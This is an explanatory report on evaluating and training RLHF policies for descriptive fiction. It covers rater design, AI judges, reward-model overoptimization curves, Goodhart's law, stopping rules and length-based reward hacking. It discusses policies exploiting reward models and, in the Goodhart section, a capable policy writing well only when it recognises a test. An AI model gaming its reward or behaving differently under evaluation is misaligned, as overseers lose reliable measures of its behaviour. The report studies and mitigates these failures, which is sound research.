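The second excerpt is a monologue in dialect. The base model mostly continues in the same voice ("it weren't anything like she'd promised me"). Two of the policy's three continuations stop the speaker after a word or two and describe a gesture, as in "The girl hiccupped, then pressed her lips together and shook her head." In the third excerpt, a woman kneels behind a man and promises never to lie to him. Each time, the policy finishes the line of speech in a few words and then describes hands, lips or breathing.

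A count over all the samples gives the same impression.

| Feature | Base model (of 9) | Trained policy (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a gesture, posture or expression | 1 | 8 |
| Adds a phrase like "her nose wrinkled in disapproval" | 1 | 4 |
| Describes the surroundings | 0 | 2 |
| Mentions a smell | 0 | 0 |

The policy seems to have learned a narrow kind of description, mostly of what people do with their bodies while they are not speaking. Even the sounds come from the body, such as a hiccup, a heavy breath and a voice trailing off. The only surroundings described are moonlight, a door and a street. The raters were instructed to look for a strong sense of the scene, but these continuations would give a reader little idea of where anyone is.

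The continuations also fit their excerpts only loosely. Besides bringing in Kaya, the policy has a woman stride out of a door, although Ailia seems to be on a journey. The base model, which brought in Ailios, makes similar mistakes, such as having a character object to a word nobody has used, so the samples don't show that training made the text less coherent.

This reading is based on nine short texts from one policy, and all three excerpts show people in tense conversation, where gestures are likely anyway. A larger test could have the policy continue a hundred passages about empty rooms or bad weather. If people with wide eyes kept appearing in them, the narrow reading would be right.

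### Designing a better test

A sounder evaluation would use new raters who had no part in the training data, and give them new instructions. If they studied the researchers' labelled examples, they might adopt the earlier raters' interpretation of "vividly descriptive". A plainer question, such as which passage makes the scene easier to picture, would avoid this. To measure the effect, both groups could judge the same continuations. If the earlier raters preferred the policy's continuations for 86% of excerpts and the new raters for 70%, much of the policy's advantage would depend on who was judging and how they understood the task.

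The researchers are a poor choice for the new panel. Ziegler and colleagues often labelled results to check their models during the project, because they trusted themselves to do it honestly. But they felt uneasy about publishing the numbers and did so only once.

Raters should answer separate questions about descriptiveness, coherence with the excerpt and overall preference. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had expert writers compare pairs of excerpts in the style of a famous author, one by a person and one by an AI model trained on that author's books. The experts judged the AI text closer to the author's style in 81% of pairs but better written in only 62%. Judging style alone would have made the AI look much stronger than it was. A policy trained for descriptiveness could similarly do better on descriptiveness than on overall preference, and the 2019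 test could not have detected this.

Giving the three questions to different raters is safer, since someone who has just chosen the more vivid text may favor it again on the next question. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked raters to explain their choices in two to five sentences that referred to specific parts of the text. For descriptiveness, these explanations would show whether raters were responding to the scene or only to mentions of hands and eyes.

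Raters should also compare the policy with a stronger baseline, a current language model prompted to continue the passage with vivid physical detail at the same length. Beating the base model shows that training had an effect, but the policy has to beat the prompted model to show that training was worth the trouble. Its win rate against the prompted model will probably be closer to 50%, where 1,024 excerpts give a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

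Raters should not know which system wrote which text. The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* reports on three experiments by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, with 2,587 participants. Readers in the first experiment rated stories by ChatGPT above stories from literary journals, but a label saying that a person had written the story raised its rating whether or not the label was true. With only three stories of each kind, the experiment is weak evidence about AI fiction in general. The effect of the label is better supported, since Haverals found the same with literary passages. Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* reports that readers did about as well as chance at telling which of two stories a person had written.

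### Several training runs

To measure how much results vary by chance between training runs, researchers have to repeat the whole procedure, including fitting the reward model, with new random seeds. This need not require more human judgments, since testing five policies on 200 excerpts each takes 3,000 votes in total, slightly fewer than the 2019 test used for a single policy.

Suppose the five win rates are 86%, 79%, 88%, 82% and 85%. Their mean is 84% and their standard deviation is 3.5 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 1.6 points. With so few runs, a 95% margin needs a multiplier of about 2.8 instead of 2, so the result is 84%, give or take 4.4 points. This is twice as wide as the margin for a single policy, but it applies to the training method, not just to one policy trained with it. It also includes the error from the choice of excerpts, because each policy was tested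 on only 200 of them.

The worst run is also worth examining. A developer who plans to train and release a single policy needs to know how bad an unlucky run can be, and the average doesn't show this.

### Measuring variety

A rater who sees four continuations at a time can't notice that a policy gives every character wide eyes. The policy could win nearly every comparison and still be tiresome to read for an hour. Measuring variety requires many samples, such as 20 continuations for each of 100 excerpts.

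*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* uses three kinds of measure that suit this purpose. It applies them within single stories, but they also work on a pool of continuations.

- Word variety counts the distinct tokens in the pool and divides by the number we would expect from random draws. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a text of C tokens, the expected number is V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C). For 100 continuations of 24 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, it is about 2,344, so a pool with 700 distinct tokens scores 0.30. Real text always falls well short of 1 because it repeats words like "the", so only the difference between two models matters.
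- Variety of meaning uses a small model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs. For 20 continuations of one excerpt, there are 190 pairs.
- Sentence patterns become visible when a program replaces each word with its part of speech and compresses the result. The more often a pattern recurs, the smaller the compressed file. This could catch the habit in the second row of the table of samples, where a clause ends in a comma and a phrase about someone's nose, eyes or fingers.

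None of these measures can replace a judgment of quality. When the paper compared them with human ratings of 200 stories on 11 qualities, most of the correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive sentence patterns and how elaborate people found a story. The paper suggests that descriptive writing often uses parallel structures. A trained policy may therefore score as more repetitive partly because it is more descriptive, so a fair comparison would include vivid passages by human writers as well as the base model's output.

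### Expert and general readers

Expert and general readers can have opposite opinions of AI prose, as Chakrabarty and colleagues found with text from prompted models. *The Reader is the Metric* collects earlier results that show the same split. Average readers preferred AI text even to the work of top writers, while literary experts in two studies preferred the work of professional writers.

The reasons that raters gave Chakrabarty and Dhillon help explain it. The 131 general readers mostly praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow, and they mentioned emotional impact without saying what had produced it. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. The 28 experts wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79) and pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's voice and whether an image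 served the passage, and they marked down repetition and overwriting.

Training for descriptiveness is likely to produce repetition and overwriting, and a panel of general readers could miss these faults. Chakrabarty and colleagues found further evidence for this using software that detects AI writing. Trained readers chose a prompted text less often the more confidently the software identified it as AI-written, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. General readers didn't penalise such texts.

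General readers are still the right people to ask whether a general audience will like the text. They can probably also judge which of two short passages has more physical detail, though neither study tested this. Their low agreement makes their verdict on any one pair unreliable, even when five of them judge it, as in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study (which used three experts per pair). An average over hundreds of pairs is much steadier.

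Experts are affordable for a smaller sample. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten judgments of quality. At that rate, three expert opinions on each of 100 pairs would cost $2,250, though their pairs were far longer than the 2019 continuations. A reasonable plan is to have general readers judge the full set and experts judge 100 pairs and give written reasons.

Even experts' standards can change. After learning that they had preferred AI text, some of the experts questioned their own criteria. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have passed over something more unusual.

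### AI judges in place of people

AI judges are cheap enough to compare every version of a policy, but they clearly prefer AI prose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to choose between sections of published academic papers and versions written by the same two models. The judges preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The paper assumed that the published sections were better, which is plausible but won't be true of all of them.

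They then adjusted the judges' rubrics automatically until the rubrics favoured expert writing on a training set. The adjusted rubrics also scored the human sections higher on new papers, which shows that a rubric can reverse the preference. But a rubric could do this by rewarding signs of human authorship unrelated to quality, so it would also need to be tested on pairs where people wrote both texts or models wrote both.

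Comparing two policies avoids the choice between human and AI writing, but the judge must still be able to tell one AI text from another. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity*, an open-source AI judge rated 100 stories by five models on a scale of 1 to 5. It gave every story a 5 for creativity and for five other qualities, including elaboration, the closest of the 11 qualities to descriptiveness. On human-written stories, the judge agreed with people most on elaboration (a rank correlation of 0.31, against 0.01 for surprise), but on AI stories it could not have distinguished a descriptive policy from a flat one. Pairwise comparison would remove this ceiling effect, though the paper did not test it.

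That judge's creativity scores also followed its elaboration scores more closely than any others, whereas people's creativity scores followed qualities such as novelty and surprise. An AI judge asked for an overall preference may therefore just be rating the amount of detail again, in which case a descriptiveness policy would score well on both descriptiveness and overall preference because its text is detailed.

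In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI answers to a Polish legal exam. Its marks for style and language were close to those of the human examiners, but it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners found, and it barely distinguished the best answers from much worse ones. GPT-4o is an old model, and a single exam is limited evidence, but the result suggests trusting an AI judge more on a text's style and language than on whether its content is sound.

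*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other only 58% of the time. This gap can appear even if the judge is no better than the experts. If 70% of experts favour one report in every pair, two experts will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and a judge that always picks the favourite will agree with an individual expert 70% of the time. In that case, 68% is about as high as a judge could score, but the study covered only 10 pairs, and its margin of error runs from 54% to 80%.

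*Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested whether the training that makes a model's writing predictable also makes it prefer predictable writing as a judge. Versions of the same models from different stages of training both wrote stories and judged them. Training made the writing more predictable but barely changed the models' preferences as judges. Training does seem to cause the problem with the word "creative" described earlier, because every trained judge failed the competence check on that word and both base models passed.

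On this evidence, an AI judge is most useful for narrow questions about two texts of the same kind, such as which of two policies' continuations has more physical detail. It can pick out promising versions during development if its choices match those of fresh human raters on a few hundred pairs. Human raters should still judge overall preference and any comparison with human writing. The AI judge should also be a different model from the one that supplied the training labels or the reward, or the evaluation will have the same flaw as the 2019 evaluation.

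## How far the reward can be pushed before quality falls

Training produces a new policy after every batch, and the last one is not always the best. The reward model's score usually keeps rising because training raises it directly, but the quality it is meant to measure often rises at first, levels off and then falls. Researchers call the learned score the proxy reward and the standard it is meant to measure the gold reward. Overoptimization means optimizing the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising. In an extreme case, a 2019 policy trained without a KL penalty wrote gibberish.

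To find the turning point, researchers have to measure the gold reward many times during a run. This is expensive with human raters, since the 2019 design took about 3,000 judgments to test a single policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

### A reward model in place of raters

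The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues treated its scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing. They then optimized answers against each small model, by best-of-n sampling and by PPO, and recorded the small model's score (the proxy score) and the large model's score (the gold score) throughout. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

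One test question was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one scored highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Its gold score was therefore higher than the sponge's, though few people would agree with that ranking. Results for a single question vary this erratically, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

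### The two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas describe the average gold score. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to each experiment. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which was zero in nearly all of these runs.

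The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. The researchers chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because the alternatives fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. That formula can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

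The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α / 2β, with a peak score of α² / 4β

(A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak score of β · d

The example in the table uses invented coefficients of α = 0.8 and β = 0.16 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

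| KL (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| 20.1 | 0.37 | 1.08 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 1.07 |
| 64 | −3.84 | 0.81 |

Quality peaks at d = 2.5 with best-of-n, which is 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and at d = 4.48, or 20.1 nats, with reinforcement learning. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per excerpt to reach 16 nats, so with these coefficients the number of samples required would stop most people before quality fell far.

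The top of each curve is fairly flat. A run that stops at half the peak's KL divergence still gets 91% of the peak gain under the best-of-n formula and 95% under the other. A run that continues to twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 83% and 92%, respectively. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less of the gain than stopping late by the same factor.

Small changes in the coefficients move the reinforcement learning peak a long way. If β is 0.20 instead of 0.24, the peak moves from 20 nats to 55. A developer who fitted the formula to the first part of a run could easily be far off in predicting when to stop.

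KL divergence also grows at different rates in the two methods. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the policy needs more of it than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. So although the descriptiveness policy moved as far from the initial policy as best-of-1,100 sampling would, it had probably exploited the reward model less. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the scores and peaks at a higher gold score.

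### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models helped, with β falling smoothly for both methods as size increased. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for every size, so nearly all the benefit came from the gain eroding more slowly.

More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. Guessing between two options gives a loss of 0.693. Averaged over model sizes, training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times reduced it only to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. These results support the 2019 decision to train on each comparison once and put any extra effort into collecting more.

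The descriptiveness policy that did poorly in 2019 had 2,500 comparisons, not far above this threshold. But the sentiment policy did well with the same number, and each of those comparisons covered four texts instead of two, so the threshold probably depends on the task and the format.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on how far the reward could be pushed. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes.

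In these runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping: a larger penalty made the policy settle sooner. At a given distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty, though penalised policies had higher proxy scores. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

In a different setup, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) found early stopping better than a KL penalty. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and stopped when a detector found signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the penalty, which the researchers say had restricted the search too much. Neither result makes it safe to drop the penalty and leave a run unattended, because someone still has to stop it.

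Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting new comparisons during training. If k reward models each cover an equal share of the distance, the final score becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the invented example, switching to a second reward model halfway through would add 0.24 × 4.48 × log 2, or about 0.75, to the gold score at d = 4.48. The paper did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances from each round can be added together. In 2019, collecting comparisons during training barely helped with descriptiveness, perhaps because the policy had not moved far enough for the first reward model to fail.

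### Why the gold reward falls

The general principle is Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, made the narrower claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen, all of which can affect descriptiveness.

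**Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high score also selects for lucky noise. Some continuations get high scores only because the raters who judged similar texts happened to click carelessly. If the gold reward and the noise both follow bell curves, the expected gold reward is

E[gold | proxy] = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

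If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise in the score has a variance of 0.5, a continuation that scores 3 above average should have a gold reward about 2 above average. This ratio stays at two thirds however high the score goes. Regressional error means that high-scoring text tends to be worse than its score suggests, but the text with the highest score still has the highest expected gold reward, so this kind of noise can't explain a fall in quality.

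In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal holds for ordinary texts but breaks down for extreme ones. Among GPT-2's usual continuations, one more physical detail nearly always makes a sentence more vivid. A reward model trained on those continuations could keep giving higher scores as a sentence added a character's eyes, lips, fingers, breath and sweat. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the model has learned too simple a rule from cases where the rule itself changes outside the familiar range. Both seem possible here, since readers may stop picturing a scene once a sentence becomes a list.

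**Causal Goodhart** can occur when a feature goes along with the goal but doesn't produce it. Continuations without dialogue have more room for description, so a reward model might learn to favour the absence of speech. A policy could then raise its score by replacing dialogue with abstract reflections. Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of someone who hears that basketball players tend to be tall and takes up basketball in order to grow. The post notes that this problem disappears if we only choose among existing cases. By that reasoning, best-of-n should suffer less from it than training does, because dialogue-free samples from the base model do tend to contain more description.

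**Adversarial** failure occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. In a well-known but possibly untrue story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. On a smaller scale, a careless rater in the 2019 project could pass the early quality checks by always answering 7 or 8. A policy would have to be much more capable to exploit the measure deliberately, for example by writing vividly only when it recognised a test.

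The proxy score rises roughly in line with d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional error. They expect causal error to look much the same. They attribute the fall in gold reward, and so most of the β term, to extremal error. That fits with β shrinking as reward models got larger, if larger models generalise better to unusual text. The interpretation is plausible, but no experiment separated the effects. Noise with occasional huge errors, which the formula above does not cover, could also make the gold reward fall.

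### What the 2022 experiment leaves out

Because no person judged the answers, the experiment measures only how badly a small reward model copies a large one, not how human judgments differ from what people want. If raters reward a vivid sentence about a character who doesn't belong in the scene, the gold reward will include the same mistake. True quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold reward does.

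The gold model's labels were also unusually clean because they were always consistent, whereas the 2019 raters often disagreed. The gold and proxy models came from the same GPT-3 family, so they may have shared some errors that a person wouldn't make. Gao and colleagues saw similar-looking curves in a second set of question-answering experiments, but they didn't test fiction.

They did not expect adversarial effects either, because their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

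### Human ratings and the start of the curve

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, supply some of the missing human evidence. They start from the best possible policy for a given KL penalty. For small amounts of optimization, they prove that the gain in human ratings is approximately

gain = A · √KL + B · KL

This has the same shape as the 2022 formula for best-of-n, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. (Their paper writes d for the KL divergence itself, not its square root.) They also show where A comes from:

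A = √2 × (correlation between the proxy and human ratings) × (standard deviation of human ratings)

Suppose a reward model's scores correlate at 0.5 with human ratings of descriptiveness, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Then A is 0.71, and a move of 0.1 nats should raise the average rating by about 0.22, before the correction from B. A negative B means the gain has started to level off, but it doesn't predict a later fall.

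To test the formula, the researchers used existing collections of texts that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts, then gave high-scoring texts more weight among the other 70% and measured how much the average human rating rose. On stories, the average gain at 0.1 nats was 0.333, and the prediction was off by about 0.015. Without the correction from B, the error was only slightly larger, at 0.016. On summaries, the correction cut the error from 0.031 to 0.017. The paper tested actual reward models only on summaries, and the story test used one rater's scores instead.

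This confirms that human ratings rise at first, but it doesn't test whether they later fall. The researchers checked the formula only up to a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, while picking the best of two samples already reaches 0.19 and the descriptiveness policy was at 6. In a small training experiment, the trained policy achieved only about half the gain an ideal policy would have at the same KL divergence. That experiment used another reward model to measure the gain, but the result agrees with the 2022 finding that training uses KL divergence inefficiently.

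The method is useful before training as a check on direction. A developer could collect two ratings for each of 300 continuations and estimate A. If A is close to zero, stronger optimization is unlikely to help. The ratings must be scores because the researchers haven't extended the method to comparisons.

### How much drift the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address a gap in the 2022 results. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not describe the effect with a clean formula. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper limit on the gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats:

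gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and p is the share of texts in the comparisons that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part reflects that a policy can't improve much without changing. The M part follows from the number of texts compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and give no information about any others, so the most anyone can learn from them is which of the relevant texts is best. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of m texts is about σ√(2 log m) above average.

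They recommend a KL budget close to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. With the 5,000 comparisons from 2019 as M, the budget would be about 8.5 nats if p were 1 and 3.9 nats if p were 0.01. The 2019 target of 6 nats falls between these values, so the formula neither supports it nor rules it out.

Their experiment suggests that p is small. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then took the best of up to 8,192 answers, a KL divergence of about 8 nats. If p were 1, the gain should have stopped growing at around 3,000 comparisons, when log(pM) reached 8, but it kept growing up to 300,000. The theory's constants are loose, so the result doesn't give a reliable value for p, but it does suggest caution about using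 log(M) itself as the target.

The formula is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works, because p then cancels out. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats, and four times as many support 1.4. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 comparisons should raise the achievable gain by only about 8% if p is 1 and 16% if it is 0.01. That agrees with the very small difference raters found in 2019 between the policies trained with 5,000 and 20,000 comparisons.

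For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, while M itself explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The experiment therefore clearly shows that returns to data diminish fast, but gives weaker support for the square root. The fit was also smooth from 600 comparisons upward, which casts doubt on the 2022 threshold of about 2,000. Newer base models may need fewer examples before they start to learn.

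In the 2026 law, as in the 2022 result, the gold reward at first grows with √KL. The law gives a ceiling on the gold reward but doesn't describe how the reward falls after its peak. Like the 2022 study, the 2026 study used no human raters, and it simulated the ideal policy by reweighting samples instead of training a policy.

### Stories and the 2022 pattern

Raychev and colleagues' study of generative reward models is closer to the running example because its policies wrote stories, although its gold standard was again a model. The policies were trained with online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two stories, a judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more probable.

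Larger judges led to better policies, as in 2022, and this was still true when the judge was larger than the policy. Among the judges that gave only a verdict, the largest, with 14 billion parameters, was the best for a policy with 4 billion.

In the 2026 runs with judges that wrote out their reasoning, larger policies tended to peak earlier. Those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130. In the 2022 study, the larger policy did not peak noticeably earlier. But that study measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training steps, and a larger policy might cover the same distance in fewer steps. The surviving KL records from the 2026 runs are incomplete and smoothed, so they can't settle the question. It is safest to assume that a stopping step chosen for a small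 policy will not suit a large one.

Weaker regularization gave better results over the range tested. Direct preference optimization has a coefficient that, like the KL penalty, keeps the policy near its starting point. Lowering this coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. This is consistent with the 2022 account, in which a strong penalty can stop a policy well before its peak.

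The stopping point also changed which judge looked better. The policy whose rating fell from 803 to 501 under a trained reasoning judge finished below the one under a reasoning judge with no special training, which had a lower peak but ended at 542. Comparing the two only at the end of the run would have favored the judge with no special training.

Even stopping where the gold model's ratings peak can be a bad choice. In one setting with a verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at that point began with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so its ratings could keep rising as the openings became more alike.

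### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that provably stops optimization before the true reward falls. The rule worked in every case, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The tests used small simulated problems, far simpler than writing.

*EvalStop* (2026) takes a more practical approach and stops a run when scores on a separate evaluation get worse. In a simulation that mixed healthy runs with ones that were exploiting their reward, 98% of the runs it flagged were exploiting the reward, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point, or waiting for the loss to level off, did worse. The method has yet to be tried on real training runs, but everything above is consistent with its principle that the decision to stop needs a signal that training isn't optimizing.

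For descriptiveness, that signal should come from people. The following practical rule combines these results, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Its thresholds are choices that a developer can adjust.

1. Before training, have raters compare single samples from the base model with the best of 4, 16, 64 and 256. If their preference stops growing at some n, record the average reward score there. Because the two methods look alike when plotted against the proxy score, this is a rough warning level for the trained policy.
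2. During training, save the policy at about 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 nats. These points are evenly spaced in √KL, which is how the early gains grow.
3. At each point, show raters continuations of 400 new excerpts from the latest policy and from the best one so far, starting with the base model. Ask which they prefer overall. The latest policy becomes the best only if it wins at least 55%. Two equally good policies would produce such a result only about 2% of the time.
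4. Stop when two saved policies in a row fail to reach 55%. A single failure is weak evidence, because a policy that raters really prefer 58% of the time will still miss the threshold in about one test in nine.
5. Stop at once if separate raters find the latest policy clearly less coherent, or if many of its continuations of different excerpts begin alike. Go back to the last policy without the fault, even if a later one has a higher reward score.
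6. Test the chosen policy again with new excerpts and new raters. Picking the winner from several noisy tests favours a lucky result, which is regressional error again, so the win rate that led to the choice will tend to be too high.

With one rater per excerpt, the five comparisons in step 3 require 2,000 judgments, about two thirds of the number the 2019 researchers used for a single test.

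## Surface features the model exploits, and what repairs do

Stopping a training run early limits the damage from a flawed reward model, but the next policy trained against that model will learn to exploit the same flaw. To repair it, a developer has to know what the policy is exploiting. Often it is a surface feature of the text, such as its length, a particular phrase or the number of adjectives.

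Such a quirk forms when a feature accompanies quality in the texts that raters choose, the reward model rewards the feature itself, and the policy then supplies it in excess. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as a problem of compression. Raters have many reasons for their choices, but a reward model reduces them to one number, and easy-to-detect traits survive best. Adding another adjective is also easier than imagining a better scene. Their account organises other people's findings rather than reporting an experiment, but it fits the cases below.

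The preference for longer answers in the data can be slight. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Findeis and colleagues (2025) in which a language model followed a rule of preferring longer answers. It agreed with 57.1% of human choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots.

Training can greatly amplify a preference of that size. Suppose that when two continuations are equally vivid, raters choose the one that mentions a character's eyes 57% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the continuation with eyes higher by log(0.57/0.43), or about 0.28 points. If the rest of the score is unrelated to eyes, the best possible policy multiplies the odds of mentioning them by exp(score difference/β). A base model that mentions eyes in 20% of its continuations would do so in 62% after training at β = 0.15, and in 99%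 under the weaker penalty of β = 0.05.

### Length

Length is the best-documented surface feature that the model exploits. Some of the extra reward for length is deserved, because a longer text has room for more of what raters want, so it is hard to remove the bias without also removing the deserved reward.

The 2019 descriptiveness policy had little room to exploit length because its continuations had to end between the 16th and 24th tokens. A policy that writes whole scenes has no such limit.

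Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, measured what happens without a cap. They trained two open language models with GRPO on the scores of a Skywork reward model, using prompts people had sent to chatbots. They then repeated the training with their own repair, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR3). Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval are benchmarks of chat answers.

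| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR3 | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Under GRPO, the larger model's answers on Arena-Hard doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR3 they stayed at 1,178 tokens, while the score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Most of that rise came from reinforcement learning itself, since plain GRPO reached 90.6. The table gives no margins of error for the remaining 2.2 points, so the safer conclusion is that the extra thousand tokens were unnecessary. Longer answers may have harmed the smaller model, because its AlpacaEval score fell below where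 it started.

In the training logs, this quirk shows up as an average length that keeps climbing with the reward. Early growth alone isn't proof, because answers under GR3 also grew at first, then shrank once performance had levelled off.

### How reward rescaling works

The obvious repair is to subtract a charge for every token. The trouble is that a policy can then earn reward by being brief, whatever the quality of its text. GR3 multiplies instead:

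rescaled reward = reward × 1 / (1 + α · length / average length in the group)

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment. The table applies GR3 with α = 0.33, the value used in the paper, to four invented answers with an average length of 1,000 tokens. The last column subtracts each answer's length divided by the average length.

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | GR3 | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
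| A, good | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| B, slightly better but padded | 2,000 | 0.84 | 0.51 | −1.16 |
| C, fair | 900 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.30 |
| D, nearly empty | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Both methods rank A above B, but subtraction ranks the nearly empty answer first. A smaller penalty would avoid this in the example, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, subtraction lowered the task reward at every strength they tried.

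They chose the largest α for which, in nearly every group early in training, an answer with the group's top reward and average length still scored at least the group's average after rescaling. With α = 1, answers became much shorter but improved little over the untrained model.

GR3 requires non-negative rewards. Li and colleagues ensured this by comparing each answer's score with that of a reference answer and converting the difference to a number between 0 and 1. The normalised scores of 2019 average zero, so about half are negative. Rescaling would turn a score of −1 into −0.75 for a text of average length and −0.60 for one twice as long, so the longer of two equally poor continuations would get the higher reward.

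When all the answers in a group are equally good, only length distinguishes their rewards, and GRPO amplifies that difference by dividing by the spread of the rewards. The researchers discard groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, but the model will still learn mostly brevity from groups whose answers are nearly tied in quality.

### Stock phrases

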